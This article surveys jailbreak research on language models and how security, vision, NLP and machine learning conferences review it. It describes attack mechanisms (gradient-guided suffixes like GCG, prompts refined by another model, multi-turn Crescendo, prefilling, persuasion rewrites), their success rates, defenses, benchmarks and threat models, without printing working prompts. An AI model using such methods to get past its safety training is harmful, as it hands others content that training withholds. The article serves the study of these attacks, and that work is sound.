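# How security, vision, NLP and machine learning conferences evaluate jailbreak research

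## What jailbreak papers claim and where they appear

Large language models are first trained on vast amounts of text, some of which deals with weapons, fraud or malicious software. Companies that put these models into chatbots do not want them to give this knowledge to anyone who asks, so they add safety training. *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) mentions two common parts of this training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's responses, and developers train it toward the ones people prefer. In red teaming, testers try to provoke harmful responses so that developers can correct them. Safety training is meant to make the model refuse harmful requests.

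A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content its safety training should make it refuse. Users found many for the early releases of ChatGPT. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two reasons why they work. The first is "competing objectives", where a model's capabilities conflict with its safety goals and the attacker exploits the conflict. The second is "mismatched generalization", where the model is capable in a domain that safety training failed to reach, such as a language it reads well but for which its training included few examples of refusal.

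There is also a formal definition. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of the type security researchers call a systematization of knowledge, start from a harmful request $P_{\text{harm}}$ that the safety-trained model $M$ would normally refuse. The attacker applies some transformation $T$ to the request and sends the result to the model, which returns a response $R$:

$$P_{\text{j}} = T(P_{\text{harm}}), \qquad R = M(P_{\text{j}}).$$

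The jailbreak succeeds if $\text{Judge}(R, P_{\text{harm}})$ is true, where the judge is any procedure that decides whether the response $R$ fulfils the intent of the original request $P_{\text{harm}}$. The judge receives $P_{\text{harm}}$ rather than the transformed prompt $P_{\text{j}}$, because the transformation can change the wording so much that the intent is hard to recognise. An attempt therefore fails if the model answers $P_{\text{j}}$ without refusing but the response contains nothing harmful.

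Researchers differ on which attacks count as jailbreaks. Xu and colleagues exclude prefilling, in which the attacker writes the opening words of the model's answer. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2025) uses prefilling against Anthropic's Claude models. Chu and colleagues include an attack that leaves the request unchanged and alters only the settings that control how the model picks its words. Success rates from different papers may therefore come from attackers with quite different capabilities.

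### Attacks, defenses and benchmarks

An attack paper's basic claim is that some method gets past safety training. Papers usually report this as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of tested harmful requests for which the judge finds a success. The rate means little without the test conditions. *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, 2024) rewrote requests with persuasion techniques and reported an ASR above 92% on Llama-2-7b-Chat, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in ten trials. This result applies to those three models with ten attempts, and doesn't establish the success rate for a single attempt.

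Other attack papers emphasise different advantages. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2024) automates the process by using a second language model to refine the prompts. It needs only black-box access, meaning the ability to send inputs and see outputs. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) emphasises how few queries its attack needs. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) presents Crescendo, an attack spread over several turns of a conversation. The best-known attack, GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), comes from a 2023 preprint by Zou and colleagues, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They used open models, whose weights are public, to generate strings of characters automatically, and reported that the strings also worked on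 other models. The Center for AI Safety, whose researchers took part in the work, called safety controls "almost useless" against the attack in its *AI Safety Newsletter #17*.

Xu and colleagues sorted 34 published attacks into seven classes by mechanism. About two thirds fall into three classes: attacks guided by signals such as gradients or output probabilities, attacks that use manipulative strategies designed by people, and attacks in which another language model writes the prompts.

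A post on ICLR Blogposts, the blog track of a machine learning conference, questions whether so many jailbreak papers are worthwhile. It compares jailbreak research to the ImageNet competition, in which teams of vision researchers competed for accuracy on one set of images. Its author values papers that uncover a new vulnerability but sees little academic interest in those that exploit a known one slightly better. He points out that researchers still test robustness with the original GCG rather than its marginally improved successors. Colleagues objected that incremental work draws people into the field and builds knowledge that may later lead to something larger. He largely agreed, though he would rather see them work on more promising problems. A claim that a kind of weakness exists could also stay true for years, longer than a claim that a variant is five points better on particular models,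 which may no longer hold once those models are replaced.

Defense papers make a double claim: attacks succeed less often, and the model stays useful to everyone else. Xu and colleagues group defenses by where they act:

- on the user's input, before the model sees it;
- in the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives the model;
- in the model's weights, through further training;
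- during generation, while the model is choosing its words;
- on the finished response, before the user sees it.

Defense papers claim that a model resists attacks and remains useful, and both are hard to establish. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025) points out that researchers could once check usefulness by measuring accuracy on a single task, but now have to determine whether a model has kept its general abilities. Security is hard to establish because a defender's claim covers attacks that nobody has tried yet, whereas an attacker can show that an attack works with one good demonstration. Xu and colleagues partly attribute the smaller number and variety of defense papers, compared with attack papers, to this asymmetry. SmoothLLM, by Robey, Wong and colleagues, is one of the better-known defenses.

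Benchmark papers typically provide a set of harmful requests, a judge and rules for running both, and they claim that the resulting comparisons are fair and informative. Chu and colleagues justified their benchmark on the grounds that earlier papers compared a new attack with only a few others, sometimes in settings where the model's safety training was not properly in effect. They ran 17 attacks against nine models on 160 forbidden questions, ten for each of 16 categories of violation, and then added eight defenses. JailbreakBench, by Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, is another open benchmark for text models. *MM-SafetyBench*, by Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), is for models that also take images.

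Papers often combine these types of claim, so it is safer to classify the claims than the papers. Liu and colleagues also reported an attack, in which a plain image related to the harmful question was enough to compromise many models. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studied jailbreak prompts that people were already sharing online. *Jailbroken* mainly contributes an explanation.

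### Four families of conference and one meeting place

Computer scientists publish mainly at conferences with peer review, and jailbreak papers go to four groups of them.

The main security conferences are the USENIX Security Symposium, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, ACM CCS and NDSS. They have long covered network intrusions, phishing, malware and software flaws. USENIX now lists jailbreaks among the attacks it welcomes papers on, but it states in its guidance for the 2027 symposium that the symposium "remains a systems security venue" and will reject, without review, machine learning papers that do not matter to the systems security community.

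The vision conferences are CVPR, ICCV and ECCV. Before language models, attack researchers at these conferences studied image classifiers, which are programs that assign a label to a picture. They looked for small changes to the picture that produce a wrong label. Success was easy to count because the label was either right or wrong.

ACL, EMNLP and NAACL make up the natural language processing (NLP) family, whose researchers built and tested text models for tasks such as translation and classifying reviews as favourable or hostile. Some of the attack tools come from this field. A 2025 ACL tutorial, *LLM Security*, traces GCG back to AutoPrompt, a method its inventors demonstrated on review classification.

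The machine learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, cover learning methods themselves, regardless of the type of data. Jailbreaks have become a regular subject at these conferences, and the ICML 2026 programme included a session of talks called *AI Safety & Jailbreaks*.

SaTML, the IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning, falls between the security conferences and the machine learning conferences. One aim in the first call for papers, which Papernot circulated in May 2022, was "a unified, coherent scientific community" around trustworthy learning systems. The first conference was in February 2023. In its announcement of the fourth, in Munich in March 2026, the IEEE invited work on attacks, defenses, verification, privacy, forensics and fairness.

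The boundaries between these conferences are not strict. *Do Anything Now*, which appeared at a security conference, shares three authors, Shen, Backes and Zhang, with *JailbreakRadar*, which appeared at ACL. The ICML session included an attack on image-editing models, which would have suited a vision conference just as well.

### Where well-known papers ended up

The table gives the final venue of eleven papers. Robey's own publication list is the source for the SaTML entry.

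| Paper | Main contribution | First on arXiv | Final venue | Family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, *Jailbroken* | explanation and attacks | July 2023 | NeurIPS 2023 | machine learning |
| Zou and colleagues, GCG | attack | July 2023 | none (preprint) | none |
| Shen and colleagues, *Do Anything Now* | study of prompts in circulation | August 2023 | ACM CCS 2024 | security |
| Robey and colleagues, SmoothLLM | defense | October 2023 | TMLR 2025 | none (journal) |
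| Chao and colleagues, *Twenty Queries* | attack | October 2023 | SaTML 2025 | SaTML |
| Liu and colleagues, *MM-SafetyBench* | benchmark | November 2023 | ECCV 2024 | vision |
| Mehrotra and colleagues, *Tree of Attacks* | attack | December 2023 | NeurIPS 2024 | machine learning |
| Zeng and colleagues, *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs* | attack | January 2024 | ACL 2024 | NLP |
| Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, JailbreakBench | benchmark | spring 2024 | NeurIPS 2024 | machine learning |
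| Russinovich and colleagues, Crescendo | attack | April 2024 | USENIX Security 2025 | security |
| Andriushchenko and colleagues, *Simple Adaptive Attacks* | attack | April 2024 | ICLR 2025 | machine learning |

All eleven papers were public on arXiv, a website where authors post papers without peer review, before any conference or journal published them. *Jailbroken* appeared at a conference about five months later, Crescendo after 16 months and *Twenty Queries* after 18. GCG, one of the most influential papers in the field, has still not appeared at a conference or in a journal. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), which came out more than three years after GCG, cites it only by its arXiv number.

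According to the ACL tutorial, a new exploit usually starts in small private groups, reaches social media within a week and arXiv after one to three months, and appears in a peer-reviewed publication between day 100 and day 400 or later. The providers of the large models tend to react in the first days. By the time reviewers approve a paper, other researchers may have built on it and the provider may have fixed the vulnerability. The text can also change before publication. Russinovich and colleagues posted three versions of the Crescendo paper between April 2024 and February 2025, so a team that tested the attack early worked from a different version than the one in the proceedings.

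A list at Waseda University collected 2,806 arXiv papers on adversarial machine learning, a field much wider than jailbreaks, between mid-September 2025 and the start of September 2026. The list uses a trained classifier to pick out the papers. Conferences select from these papers, usually after readers have begun to use them.

### Four ways a claim can hold up

To say that a published result "held up" can mean at least four things.

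1. **The number repeats.** Someone runs the original setup with the original judge and gets about the same rate. Even this is not automatic. The ACL tutorial contrasts ordinary software exploits, which tend to work every time, with attacks on language models, whose output varies from run to run. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) adds that the usual sets of test requests are too small to give reliable results.
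2. **It survives a better judge.** The rate stays roughly where it was when a more accurate procedure, such as careful human reading, decides what counts as a success.
3. **It transfers to later models.** The attack or defense still works on models that came out after the paper.
4. **A defense survives an adaptive attack**, one that somebody designed with knowledge of that particular defense.

A defense result can be reproducible and still fail three other tests, even when nobody misreports anything. In an invented example, a team trains a model to begin its reply to any suspicious request with an apology. On 100 harmful requests, a known attack succeeds 80 times before this training and 5 times after it, as judged by a keyword search that counts every reply containing an apology as a refusal. A second team runs the same code and gets a similar result, 6 successes. When people read the replies,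 they find that 40 of the apologies are followed by the harmful content the user asked for, which brings the total to 46 successes. On next year's model, also judged by people, the attack succeeds 62 times without the apology training and 58 times with it, so the benefit has nearly disappeared. An attacker who knows about the training then designs an attack around it and succeeds 90 times on the first team's trained model.

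Some of these failures are more serious than others. When a better judge shows that a reported number is wrong, the number never measured what its authors said it did. An attack that no longer works on later models may have been described correctly, and developers may have fixed the weakness because of the paper. If an adaptive attack breaks a defense, the defense has failed at its purpose, even if every figure in the paper was right for the attacks its authors tried.

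The next questions are how the four families differ in what they require of a jailbreak paper before accepting it, and whether the place of publication predicts which claims last, in any of the four senses. The second will be hard to answer definitively, because the same people publish in several families and a paper may be more than a year old when it reaches its venue. If security papers lasted longer than vision papers, the reason might be the reviewers, the authors, the choice of subject or the extra year of revision.

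## How papers are reviewed at each kind of conference

Computer science conferences review complete papers, and researchers treat acceptance much as other fields treat publication in a journal. Program chairs run the process and, at the larger conferences, share the work with area chairs, who each oversee a batch of papers. Several reviewers read each paper and recommend a decision, usually after the authors have answered their criticisms in a rebuttal. The review is double-blind, so reviewers and authors do not learn each other's names from the conference. But most of these conferences let authors post the paper on arXiv under their own names during review, so the reviewer of a much-discussed jailbreak paper may know who wrote it.

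Suppose a team submits a paper on a new black-box attack and reports an ASR of 80%, with a language model as the judge. The reviewers like the idea but distrust the number, because nobody has compared the judge's labels with human ones. The team could have people label 200 responses in about a week. Whether the new labels can still help the paper depends on the conference's review procedure.

### Security: few outcomes and long waits

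The USENIX Security Symposium takes papers in two cycles a year. For the first cycle of the 2027 symposium, USENIX set a deadline of 25 August 2026, with early rejections on 6 October, a week for rebuttals from 5 November and decisions on 3 December. Authors whose papers are rejected early don't get to write a rebuttal. Reviewers judge originality, relevance, scientific rigor, correctness and clarity. The committee can accept a paper, reject it, or accept it "on shepherd approval", in which case a committee member, the shepherd, checks that the authors make the changes the reviewers want. Examples include text changes, clarifications and a discussion of limitations, and authors have 12 days to make them. The invented team would do best to report its human labels in the rebuttal. After that, a shepherd could at least require the team to state in the paper that nobody had checked the judge.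 If the committee rejects the paper, the team cannot submit it to the second cycle of the same symposium.

ACM CCS has a decision that suits the team better, the minor revision. According to the 2026 *Call for Papers*, reviewers can request one, and it may include small experiments. The authors explain in a separate note how they addressed the comments, and the reviewers then accept or reject the new version. In the first cycle of 2026, there were eight weeks between the decisions and the deadline for approving revisions, which is plenty of time to label 200 responses. The rebuttal period lasted only three or four days in both cycles.

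CCS also differs in who reviews papers. It has several tracks, each with its own chairs and program committee, and attacks on language models belong in the track on the security and privacy of machine learning. Authors have to justify their choice of track. Specialists therefore review most of these papers, but CCS warns authors that any committee member may have to review any paper, and advises them to write introductions that a general security researcher can follow. Reviewers judge papers on practical importance, novelty, quality of execution and presentation.

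The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy has the strictest rules of the three. For 2027, its committee can only accept or reject papers, without conditions. Papers that reach the second round of reviewing get either an interactive or a non-interactive rebuttal, as the committee decides. Authors may include new material only in an interactive rebuttal, and only if the reviewers asked for it. Breaking either rule means immediate rejection. The invented team can therefore use its labels only if its reviewers request them.

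If the committee rejects the paper, the team must wait a year from the original submission date before resubmitting it to the symposium. This applies even if the team completely rewrites the paper. The symposium counts a paper as a resubmission if the authors are the same or similar, the intellectual contribution is very similar, and a reviewer could summarise both versions in much the same way. If the paper attacks commercial models, the team may have to repeat its experiments on models released in the meantime. The symposium used to be more flexible. *An Analysis of the Peer Review Process in Security* (Doupé, 2025) lists major revisions among its possible decisions in every year from 2018 to 2022.

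The final PDF of each paper accepted at the symposium includes a meta-review of under 500 words, which gives the committee's reasons for accepting the paper and its concerns about it. The authors see a draft when they learn of the acceptance. They can fix some of the problems, after which a shepherd deletes the resolved concerns, or they can publish a reply of up to 500 words. If the invented team's paper were accepted even though the team hadn't checked its judge, the meta-review might include that concern. If the team added the labels after acceptance, the concern would probably be deleted. The published concerns are therefore the ones that remained unresolved, and they are a poor guide to everything the reviewers originally wanted. None of the eleven well-known papers in the earlier table appeared at this symposium, so none of them has such a meta-review.

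### Machine learning: scores and open discussion

According to the *Main Track Handbook* of NeurIPS (2026), reviewers score quality, clarity, significance and originality from 1 to 4, the paper as a whole from 1 to 6, and their own confidence from 1 to 5. An overall 6 is for technically flawless work with groundbreaking impact. A 2 would suit a paper with technical flaws, weak evaluation and inadequate reproducibility. Reviewers also ask the authors questions, ideally three to five, and the organisers encourage them to say which answers would raise or lower the score.

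At NeurIPS, the meaning of the four criteria depends on the type of contribution, which authors choose when they submit. For most papers, NeurIPS defines quality as technical soundness, well-supported claims and honesty about weaknesses. It says that originality does not require a new method and that new insight into existing methods is equally valuable. A team that retests published jailbreaks could rely on this. NeurIPS also has a type for negative results, which might suit a paper showing that a whole approach to defense fails. But the result has to contradict a common belief, and the authors have to analyse why it occurs.

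Before the authors reply, the area chair writes an initial meta-review. If the decision is still open, the meta-review lists the few questions that matter most, and the handbook gives a missing critical baseline as an example. If all the questions get satisfactory answers, the area chair should be ready to accept the paper. The authors can respond to each review in up to 10,000 characters and report new results, but they cannot upload a revised paper, and the decision is still based on the original submission. This suits the invented team fairly well, because if the area chair lists the unchecked judge as a key question, the team knows that a week of labelling is worth the effort.

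ICLR goes further and lets authors change the paper itself. Under its 2027 rules, reviews appeared on OpenReview on 29 October 2026, and authors could upload new versions until 11 November. Software marks the differences from the original, and reviewers may ignore changes that go too far. Anyone with an account can join the discussion, but outsiders must use their real names. The people who built an earlier attack, or the defense that a new attack breaks, can therefore object in public before the decision. Reviewers and area chairs then confer in private, and decisions are due on 9 December.

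In its guide to the 2026 conference, ICLR limited the new experiments reviewers could ask for. These should be modest in scope and should test the paper's existing results more thoroughly. Checking a judge against human labels fits that description, but adding five more models might not. Area chairs could also call online meetings with the reviewers to discuss borderline papers.

ICLR requires every submission to have an author registered to review at least three papers, unless no author qualifies. To qualify, an author needs a publication at one of 25 listed conferences and journals. The list covers machine learning, NLP, vision, general AI and robotics, but it omits SaTML and all security conferences. Someone who has published only at USENIX Security and CCS therefore does not qualify, and can be on no more than one submission without a qualified co-author. The rule probably reduces the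 share of security specialists among reviewers, though many jailbreak researchers publish at several kinds of conference and qualify anyway.

### NLP: reviews that travel with the paper

ACL and its sister conferences share a reviewing service, ACL Rolling Review. According to the service's *Peer review process participants*, at least three reviewers assess the paper, and an area chair writes a meta-review with recommendations. The authors can then "commit" the paper to a conference by sending it there with its reviews, and that conference's program committee accepts or rejects it.

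ACL Rolling Review asks reviewers for separate scores for soundness and excitement, and for an overall recommendation. Soundness is about whether the evidence supports the claims, and a reviewer who gives a low score has to point out major faults in the text of the review. Excitement is a matter of personal taste and needs no such justification. ACL had already told reviewers on its 2023 review form to leave novelty and excitement out of the soundness score. A careful retest of last year's attacks can therefore get a high soundness score from a reviewer who finds it unexciting. Taste still has some influence on the overall score, which combines soundness and excitement with novelty and impact.

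The invented team could report its labels here either in the discussion with the reviewers or in a revised paper, resubmitted to a later cycle with a summary of the changes. Authors do not have to wait a year to resubmit, as they would at the security symposium. They can ask for the same reviewers, who check whether the earlier problems have been fixed and should not raise new ones unless the revision has produced contradictory or questionable results. Authors can also report a poor review, for example one that calls the work "not novel" without citing an earlier paper, and the area chair considers these complaints.

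### Vision: a short rebuttal behind closed doors

CVPR gives each paper at least three reviewers. For the 2026 conference, authors received their reviews on 22 January and had a week to write an optional rebuttal. The area chair then discussed the paper with the reviewers, drafted a meta-review and went through it with two other area chairs, a group CVPR calls a triplet. Senior area chairs and program chairs checked the results before the final decisions on 20 February.

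CVPR reviewers may ask for small checks during the rebuttal but should not demand substantial new experiments. Labelling 200 responses would probably count as a small check. CVPR also tells reviewers not to reject a paper merely because it doesn't beat the best existing results on a benchmark. ECCV's 2024 review form required reviewers to consider whether a paper lacked controlled experiments or made misleading claims, and to explain which strengths and weaknesses mattered most.

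CVPR promises that reviews and author responses "will never be made public", so a researcher who wants to know how reviewers treated a jailbreak paper there has to ask its authors.

The table sets out the main differences for all seven procedures.

| Procedure | New evidence after submission | Possible decisions | Reviews open to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security 2027 | rebuttal of one week | accept; accept on shepherd approval; reject | no provision in the call for papers |
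| ACM CCS 2026 | short rebuttal; small experiments in a minor revision | accept; minor revision; reject | no provision in the call for papers |
| IEEE Security and Privacy 2027 | only if reviewers request it | accept; reject | meta-review of accepted papers |
| NeurIPS 2026 | results in written responses; no revised paper | accept; reject | all reviews of accepted papers; rejected papers if the authors agree |
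| ICLR 2027 | revised paper during the discussion | accept; reject | all reviews, including those of rejected and withdrawn papers |
| ACL Rolling Review | discussion, then resubmission to a later cycle | recommendation, then a decision by the conference | none; anonymised data for research with consent |
| CVPR 2026 | optional rebuttal with small checks | accept; reject | none |

These rules limit how much readers can learn by comparing reviews across the families of conferences. Only ICLR publishes a full record of the papers it rejects. The NeurIPS record omits most rejected papers because their authors must choose to share them, so it may make reviewers look kinder than they are. The chairs of the 2026 USENIX Security Symposium published a report between its two cycles on how they run the process and reach decisions, but a general report cannot show why a particular jailbreak paper was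 accepted.

A single round of review takes 11 to 14 weeks from submission deadline to decision at USENIX Security, CCS, ICLR and CVPR. That alone cannot explain why Crescendo reached USENIX Security 16 months after it appeared on arXiv. Revisions, an earlier rejection, the wait for a deadline and the months between acceptance and the symposium could each account for part of such a delay.

### The reviewers' workload

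The number of submissions strains all these procedures. USENIX Security received 2,385 papers in 2025, and its chairs rejected 350 for breaking submission rules, according to figures Doupé quotes from their report. CVPR had about 900 area chairs and senior area chairs for 2026. At ACL Rolling Review, area chairs handle an average of seven papers each in the cycle before a major conference, and some handle up to twelve.

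Conferences have responded by limiting how many papers each person can submit. The IEEE symposium allows six per author in each cycle, and USENIX Security and CCS allow seven. ICLR allows 20 for the whole conference. ACL Rolling Review also allows 20, with no more than five as first author. The limits are aimed at people who submit many papers, such as the six who each had their names on at least 20 submissions to USENIX Security in 2025, including one who was on 39. Doupé thinks caps can backfire, because a professor over the limit may take their name off a student's paper, and the organisers then cannot see which committee members have a conflict of interest with that professor.

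Several conferences also penalize reviewers who neglect their reviews. CVPR may reject all of a reviewer's papers if that reviewer submits late or highly irresponsible reviews. NeurIPS hides the reviews of an author's paper until that author has finished reviewing, and can reject the papers of the most negligent reviewers.

Conferences differ on whether reviewers may use language models. CVPR forbids it at every stage. ACM CCS bars reviewers from giving any part of a submission to a public AI service but lets them use AI to check the grammar of their own text. ICLR allowed language models in 2026 if reviewers disclosed the use. NeurIPS planned an experiment for 2026 in which each reviewer could use a model supplied by the conference for some papers and none for the others. The results could show whether using a model improves reviews.

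### What reviewers ask for

The ICLR guide for 2026 reprints two reviews from earlier conferences as examples for reviewers to follow. They show what machine learning reviewers are supposed to look for, but not what a typical review of a jailbreak paper is like, because the organisers chose them for their quality and both concern reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards.

The first reviewer leans toward acceptance and offers to raise the score if the authors clear up certain points. The review includes these requests:

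- to say which theorems are new, and to explain a proof step that the reviewer could not follow;
- to show results with and without the proposed improvements in more than one setting;
- to vary the parameter at the centre of the method and report its effect and its computing cost;
- to report the settings that the authors tried but left out.

The second reviewer recommends rejection, arguing that the authors have not shown that the problem they set out to solve exists and that most of the results are not statistically significant. The reviewer asks why there are so few runs and how the authors chose their settings, and suspects that the older method did badly only because nobody had tuned it properly for the task. The reviewer lists suggestions that did not affect the score separately.

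Most of these objections would also apply to the invented jailbreak paper. Its reviewers could ask how many times the team ran the attack, which variants it tried and dropped, and whether it took as much care with rival attacks as with its own. These questions mainly test whether the result is reproducible and the comparison fair. Neither review covers how people might use the method in practice or how an opponent might adapt to it, though a reinforcement learning reviewer would have little reason to consider either.

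ACL Rolling Review has drawn two lists from this kind of experience. The first contains objections that reviewers should think twice about, such as that the method is too simple, that the results are negative or unsurprising, or that the authors could have run one more experiment. Researchers with a very simple jailbreak can cite the list if a reviewer objects to its simplicity. A demand to test a commercial model is reasonable only if it bears directly on the paper's claim.

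The second list contains faults that reviewers should look for. One is using a language model as an evaluator without enough evidence that it is reliable for the task, which is the invented team's problem. Others are picking the best result from an unknown number of trials and generalizing about language models after testing only models of a certain size. Reviewers who follow this list would question an ASR from a single small model if the authors presented it as a fact about safety training.

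Hardly any reviewers have to rerun the experiments, however. ACL Rolling Review scores reproducibility, but reviewers only judge whether the paper gives enough detail and code for someone else to repeat the work. CVPR lets reviewers check submitted code but doesn't require it, and ICLR treats supplementary material the same way. Reviewers can spot a missing experiment much more easily than a wrong number in an experiment that looks complete.

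### How much depends on chance

NeurIPS has twice measured how often two committees disagree on whether to accept the same paper. In 2014 the program chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, divided the reviewers into two independent committees and gave about a tenth of the submissions to both. The committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, or 26%. The organisers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, and the committees disagreed on 23% of them.

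These rates look better than they are, because conferences reject most papers and two committees will often agree on a rejection by luck. If each committee accepts a share $p$ of the papers at random, they disagree on a share

$$2p(1-p).$$

With $p = 0.25$, roughly the acceptance rate in these experiments, that comes to 37.5%. The real committees did better than chance, but not by a large margin. In both years, each committee would have rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. The experiments cannot show which committee was right, and they covered machine learning papers of every kind, so the rate for jailbreak papers may differ.

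No comparable experiment exists for the security conferences, but Soneji, Doupé and colleagues published an interview study at the IEEE symposium in 2022, and Doupé went over its findings in his 2025 talk. The team started from about 300 program committee members, invited 70 and interviewed 21, of whom 12 had chaired a committee. In describing how they evaluate papers, 19 of the 21 interviewees mentioned novelty, but only nine mentioned correctness, seven the paper's evaluation and six the writing. They mentioned another 12 criteria less often. They also named 52 "red flags" that count against a paper.

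One chair called novelty "definitely subjective" and said that the field has no established metrics for evaluating security. Another talked about the randomness of reviews and was reluctant to blame authors who game the system, since it works and their jobs depend on publications. A third interviewee said that low acceptance rates can tempt reviewers to look for reasons to reject. The 21 people who agreed to be interviewed for the study may not be typical, and what reviewers say they value may differ from what influences their decisions. Those who did not mention correctness may take it for granted. Still, it is uncomfortable that reviewers find novelty, the most popular criterion, so hard to define.

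Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for the disagreement in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*. They took ten criteria from thirteen sets of review guidelines, including those of CVPR, ICML, ICLR, ACL Rolling Review and CCS, and considered how far a reviewer could verify each one at the time of the decision. They rated only completeness of reporting as fairly reliable. In their classification, reviewers have partial evidence for soundness, methods, coverage of the literature, reproducibility and ethics, but no reliable standard for novelty, significance, fit with the conference or clarity. The classification is the team's own judgment, and it seems harsh on clarity, since a reviewer can at least report having failed to understand a paper. It agrees with what the security reviewers said about novelty.

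Wang and colleagues doubt that more reviewers or better training would solve the problem, because there would still be no standard. They propose having a second person check whether the evidence supports a serious criticism before the criticism can influence the decision. That might have helped authors who were harmed by an unfounded claim that their work was not new. It would help less when all the reviewers accept a weak measurement because everyone in the field uses it.

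A jailbreak claim can hold up in four ways, and some are easier to check during review than others. A committee with the code and some computing power could rerun the experiment to see whether it gives the same number. With the models' responses, it could also have people check the judge's decisions. If the paper proposes a defense, the committee can ask the authors to try an adaptive attack, though a failed attack may only mean that they did not try hard enough. The committee cannot test whether an attack will work on future models.

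## Which attackers each field assumes

Researchers set out what they assume about the attacker in a threat model. Suppose two teams each report an attack success rate of 80%. The first typed its prompts into a public chatbot and tried each request once. The second used the model's weights to run a six-hour search for each request. Most people could repeat the first attack, but few would have the equipment for the second.

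### The parts of a threat model

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, divide a threat model into the attacker's knowledge, capabilities and goal. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, add strategy, meaning how the attacker uses knowledge and capabilities to reach the goal. For jailbreaks it helps to ask five questions:

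- **Goal:** what does the attacker want from the model?
- **Access:** which parts of the system can the attacker read or change?
- **Knowledge:** what does the attacker know about the model, its training and any filters around it?
- **Budget:** how many queries, how much computing time and how much money can the attacker spend?
- **Harm:** who suffers if the attack succeeds?

An attacker's knowledge of a system can exceed their access to it. For example, a user may know that a company filters its chatbot's responses but have no way to switch the filter off.

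Jailbreaks and prompt injection differ in who is harmed. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads for someone else, such as a web page, so the user may be a victim. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, and the harm falls on other people or on the company that runs the model. Researchers often don't specify who would be harmed. The threat models in Xu and colleagues, *TASO* (2025) and *Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026) cover what the attacker wants the model to produce but not whom the response would hurt. *Diagnose Before You Refine* uses "victim" for the model itself. Without this information, a reader cannot tell whether a successful attack would help a criminal or only embarrass a company.

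*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) classifies the typical jailbreaker as an outsider with black-box access who attacks in one shot. The harm also depends on what the model can do. If it is an agent, meaning it can use tools such as a web browser or a mail program, a successful jailbreak gives the attacker those tools for the rest of the session.

### Security: a plausible attacker

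USENIX Security (for 2027) and ACM CCS (for 2026) both ask authors working on machine learning security to describe the attacker, the threat surface, and the attack's generality and practicality. CCS lets authors omit the threat model if they explain why their paper doesn't need one.

Security conferences require an attacker, which rules out studies of failures that nobody causes on purpose. For example, a team might find that a model answers more harmful questions when the prompts contain typos. This would be out of scope at USENIX Security unless the team described someone who makes the typos deliberately, because papers on robustness need "a clear security flavour". CCS also excludes work on natural noise that has no clear consequences for security.

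The threat surface consists of the parts of the system that the attacker can reach. Both conferences point out that it may extend beyond the learning algorithm. Apruzzese and colleagues give the example of Facebook, which stopped spam with four layers of defense that looked for automated activity, fake accounts, suspicious behavior and finally forbidden content. Researchers usually attack the kind of model found in the last layer, but a spammer has to get past all four. Similarly, a team that has tested only a language model without filters would struggle to justify a claim about a commercial chatbot that has them.

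As an example of generality, CCS says authors could show that an attack works across model architectures or families. This counts against a prompt that works on only one release of one model. It is also the closest these rules come to testing whether a result will last.

Neither conference sets a threshold for practicality. CCS asks for threat models that "could occur in practice" and an evaluation that fits the scenario in the paper. If the introduction describes a fraudster with an ordinary chat account, the experiments should not give the attacker the model's weights. An attack would be hard to defend as practical if it needed weights that the developer keeps secret, or so many queries that the provider would notice.

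CCS also excludes collections of examples and "trial-and-error probes", which rules out jailbreak papers that only list clever prompts that worked. Papers can still study prompts written by people. For their CCS 2024 paper, Shen and colleagues systematically collected and analysed prompts that users had shared online, and CCS lists systematic descriptions of a problem among the contributions it wants. People often discover new weaknesses by trying things out, but they have to add a proper study before submitting to CCS. The conference likewise rejects purely theoretical work on machine learning that gives no security insight anyone could act on.

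### Vision: a limit on the change to the picture

Vision researchers inherited a much more exact attacker from their work on image classifiers. The attacker takes a picture $x$ and adds a change $d$:

$$x' = x + d, \qquad \max_i |d_i| \le \frac{8}{255}.$$

A digital picture stores the red, green and blue of each pixel as numbers from 0 to 255. The attacker may change every number, but none by more than 8, or about 3% of the range. A person would hardly notice the result, but a picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 such numbers, so the attacker has many possible changes to choose from. The attack succeeds if the classifier labels the original picture correctly and the altered one incorrectly.

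This made results comparable, because two teams using the same pictures, classifier and limit gave their attackers the same powers. The search for $d$ was fairly standard too. In his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini said that gradient descent, which follows the model's gradients toward a wrong answer, was basically the only way to generate adversarial pictures. Anyone testing a defense therefore knew where to start.

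Researchers also kept the change small so that the picture's correct label would stay the same. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that someone who replaces a picture of a cat with one of a dog has not attacked a classifier, because the correct label has changed as well. This reason for the limit doesn't apply to jailbreaks. The model should refuse to give instructions for a bomb whatever picture the user uploads, so the attacker can use any picture.

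A jailbreaker has little reason to hide changes to a picture, because the same person makes and uploads it. Concealment matters in other cases, such as when an attacker plants a picture for somebody else's model to read or when a person checks uploads.

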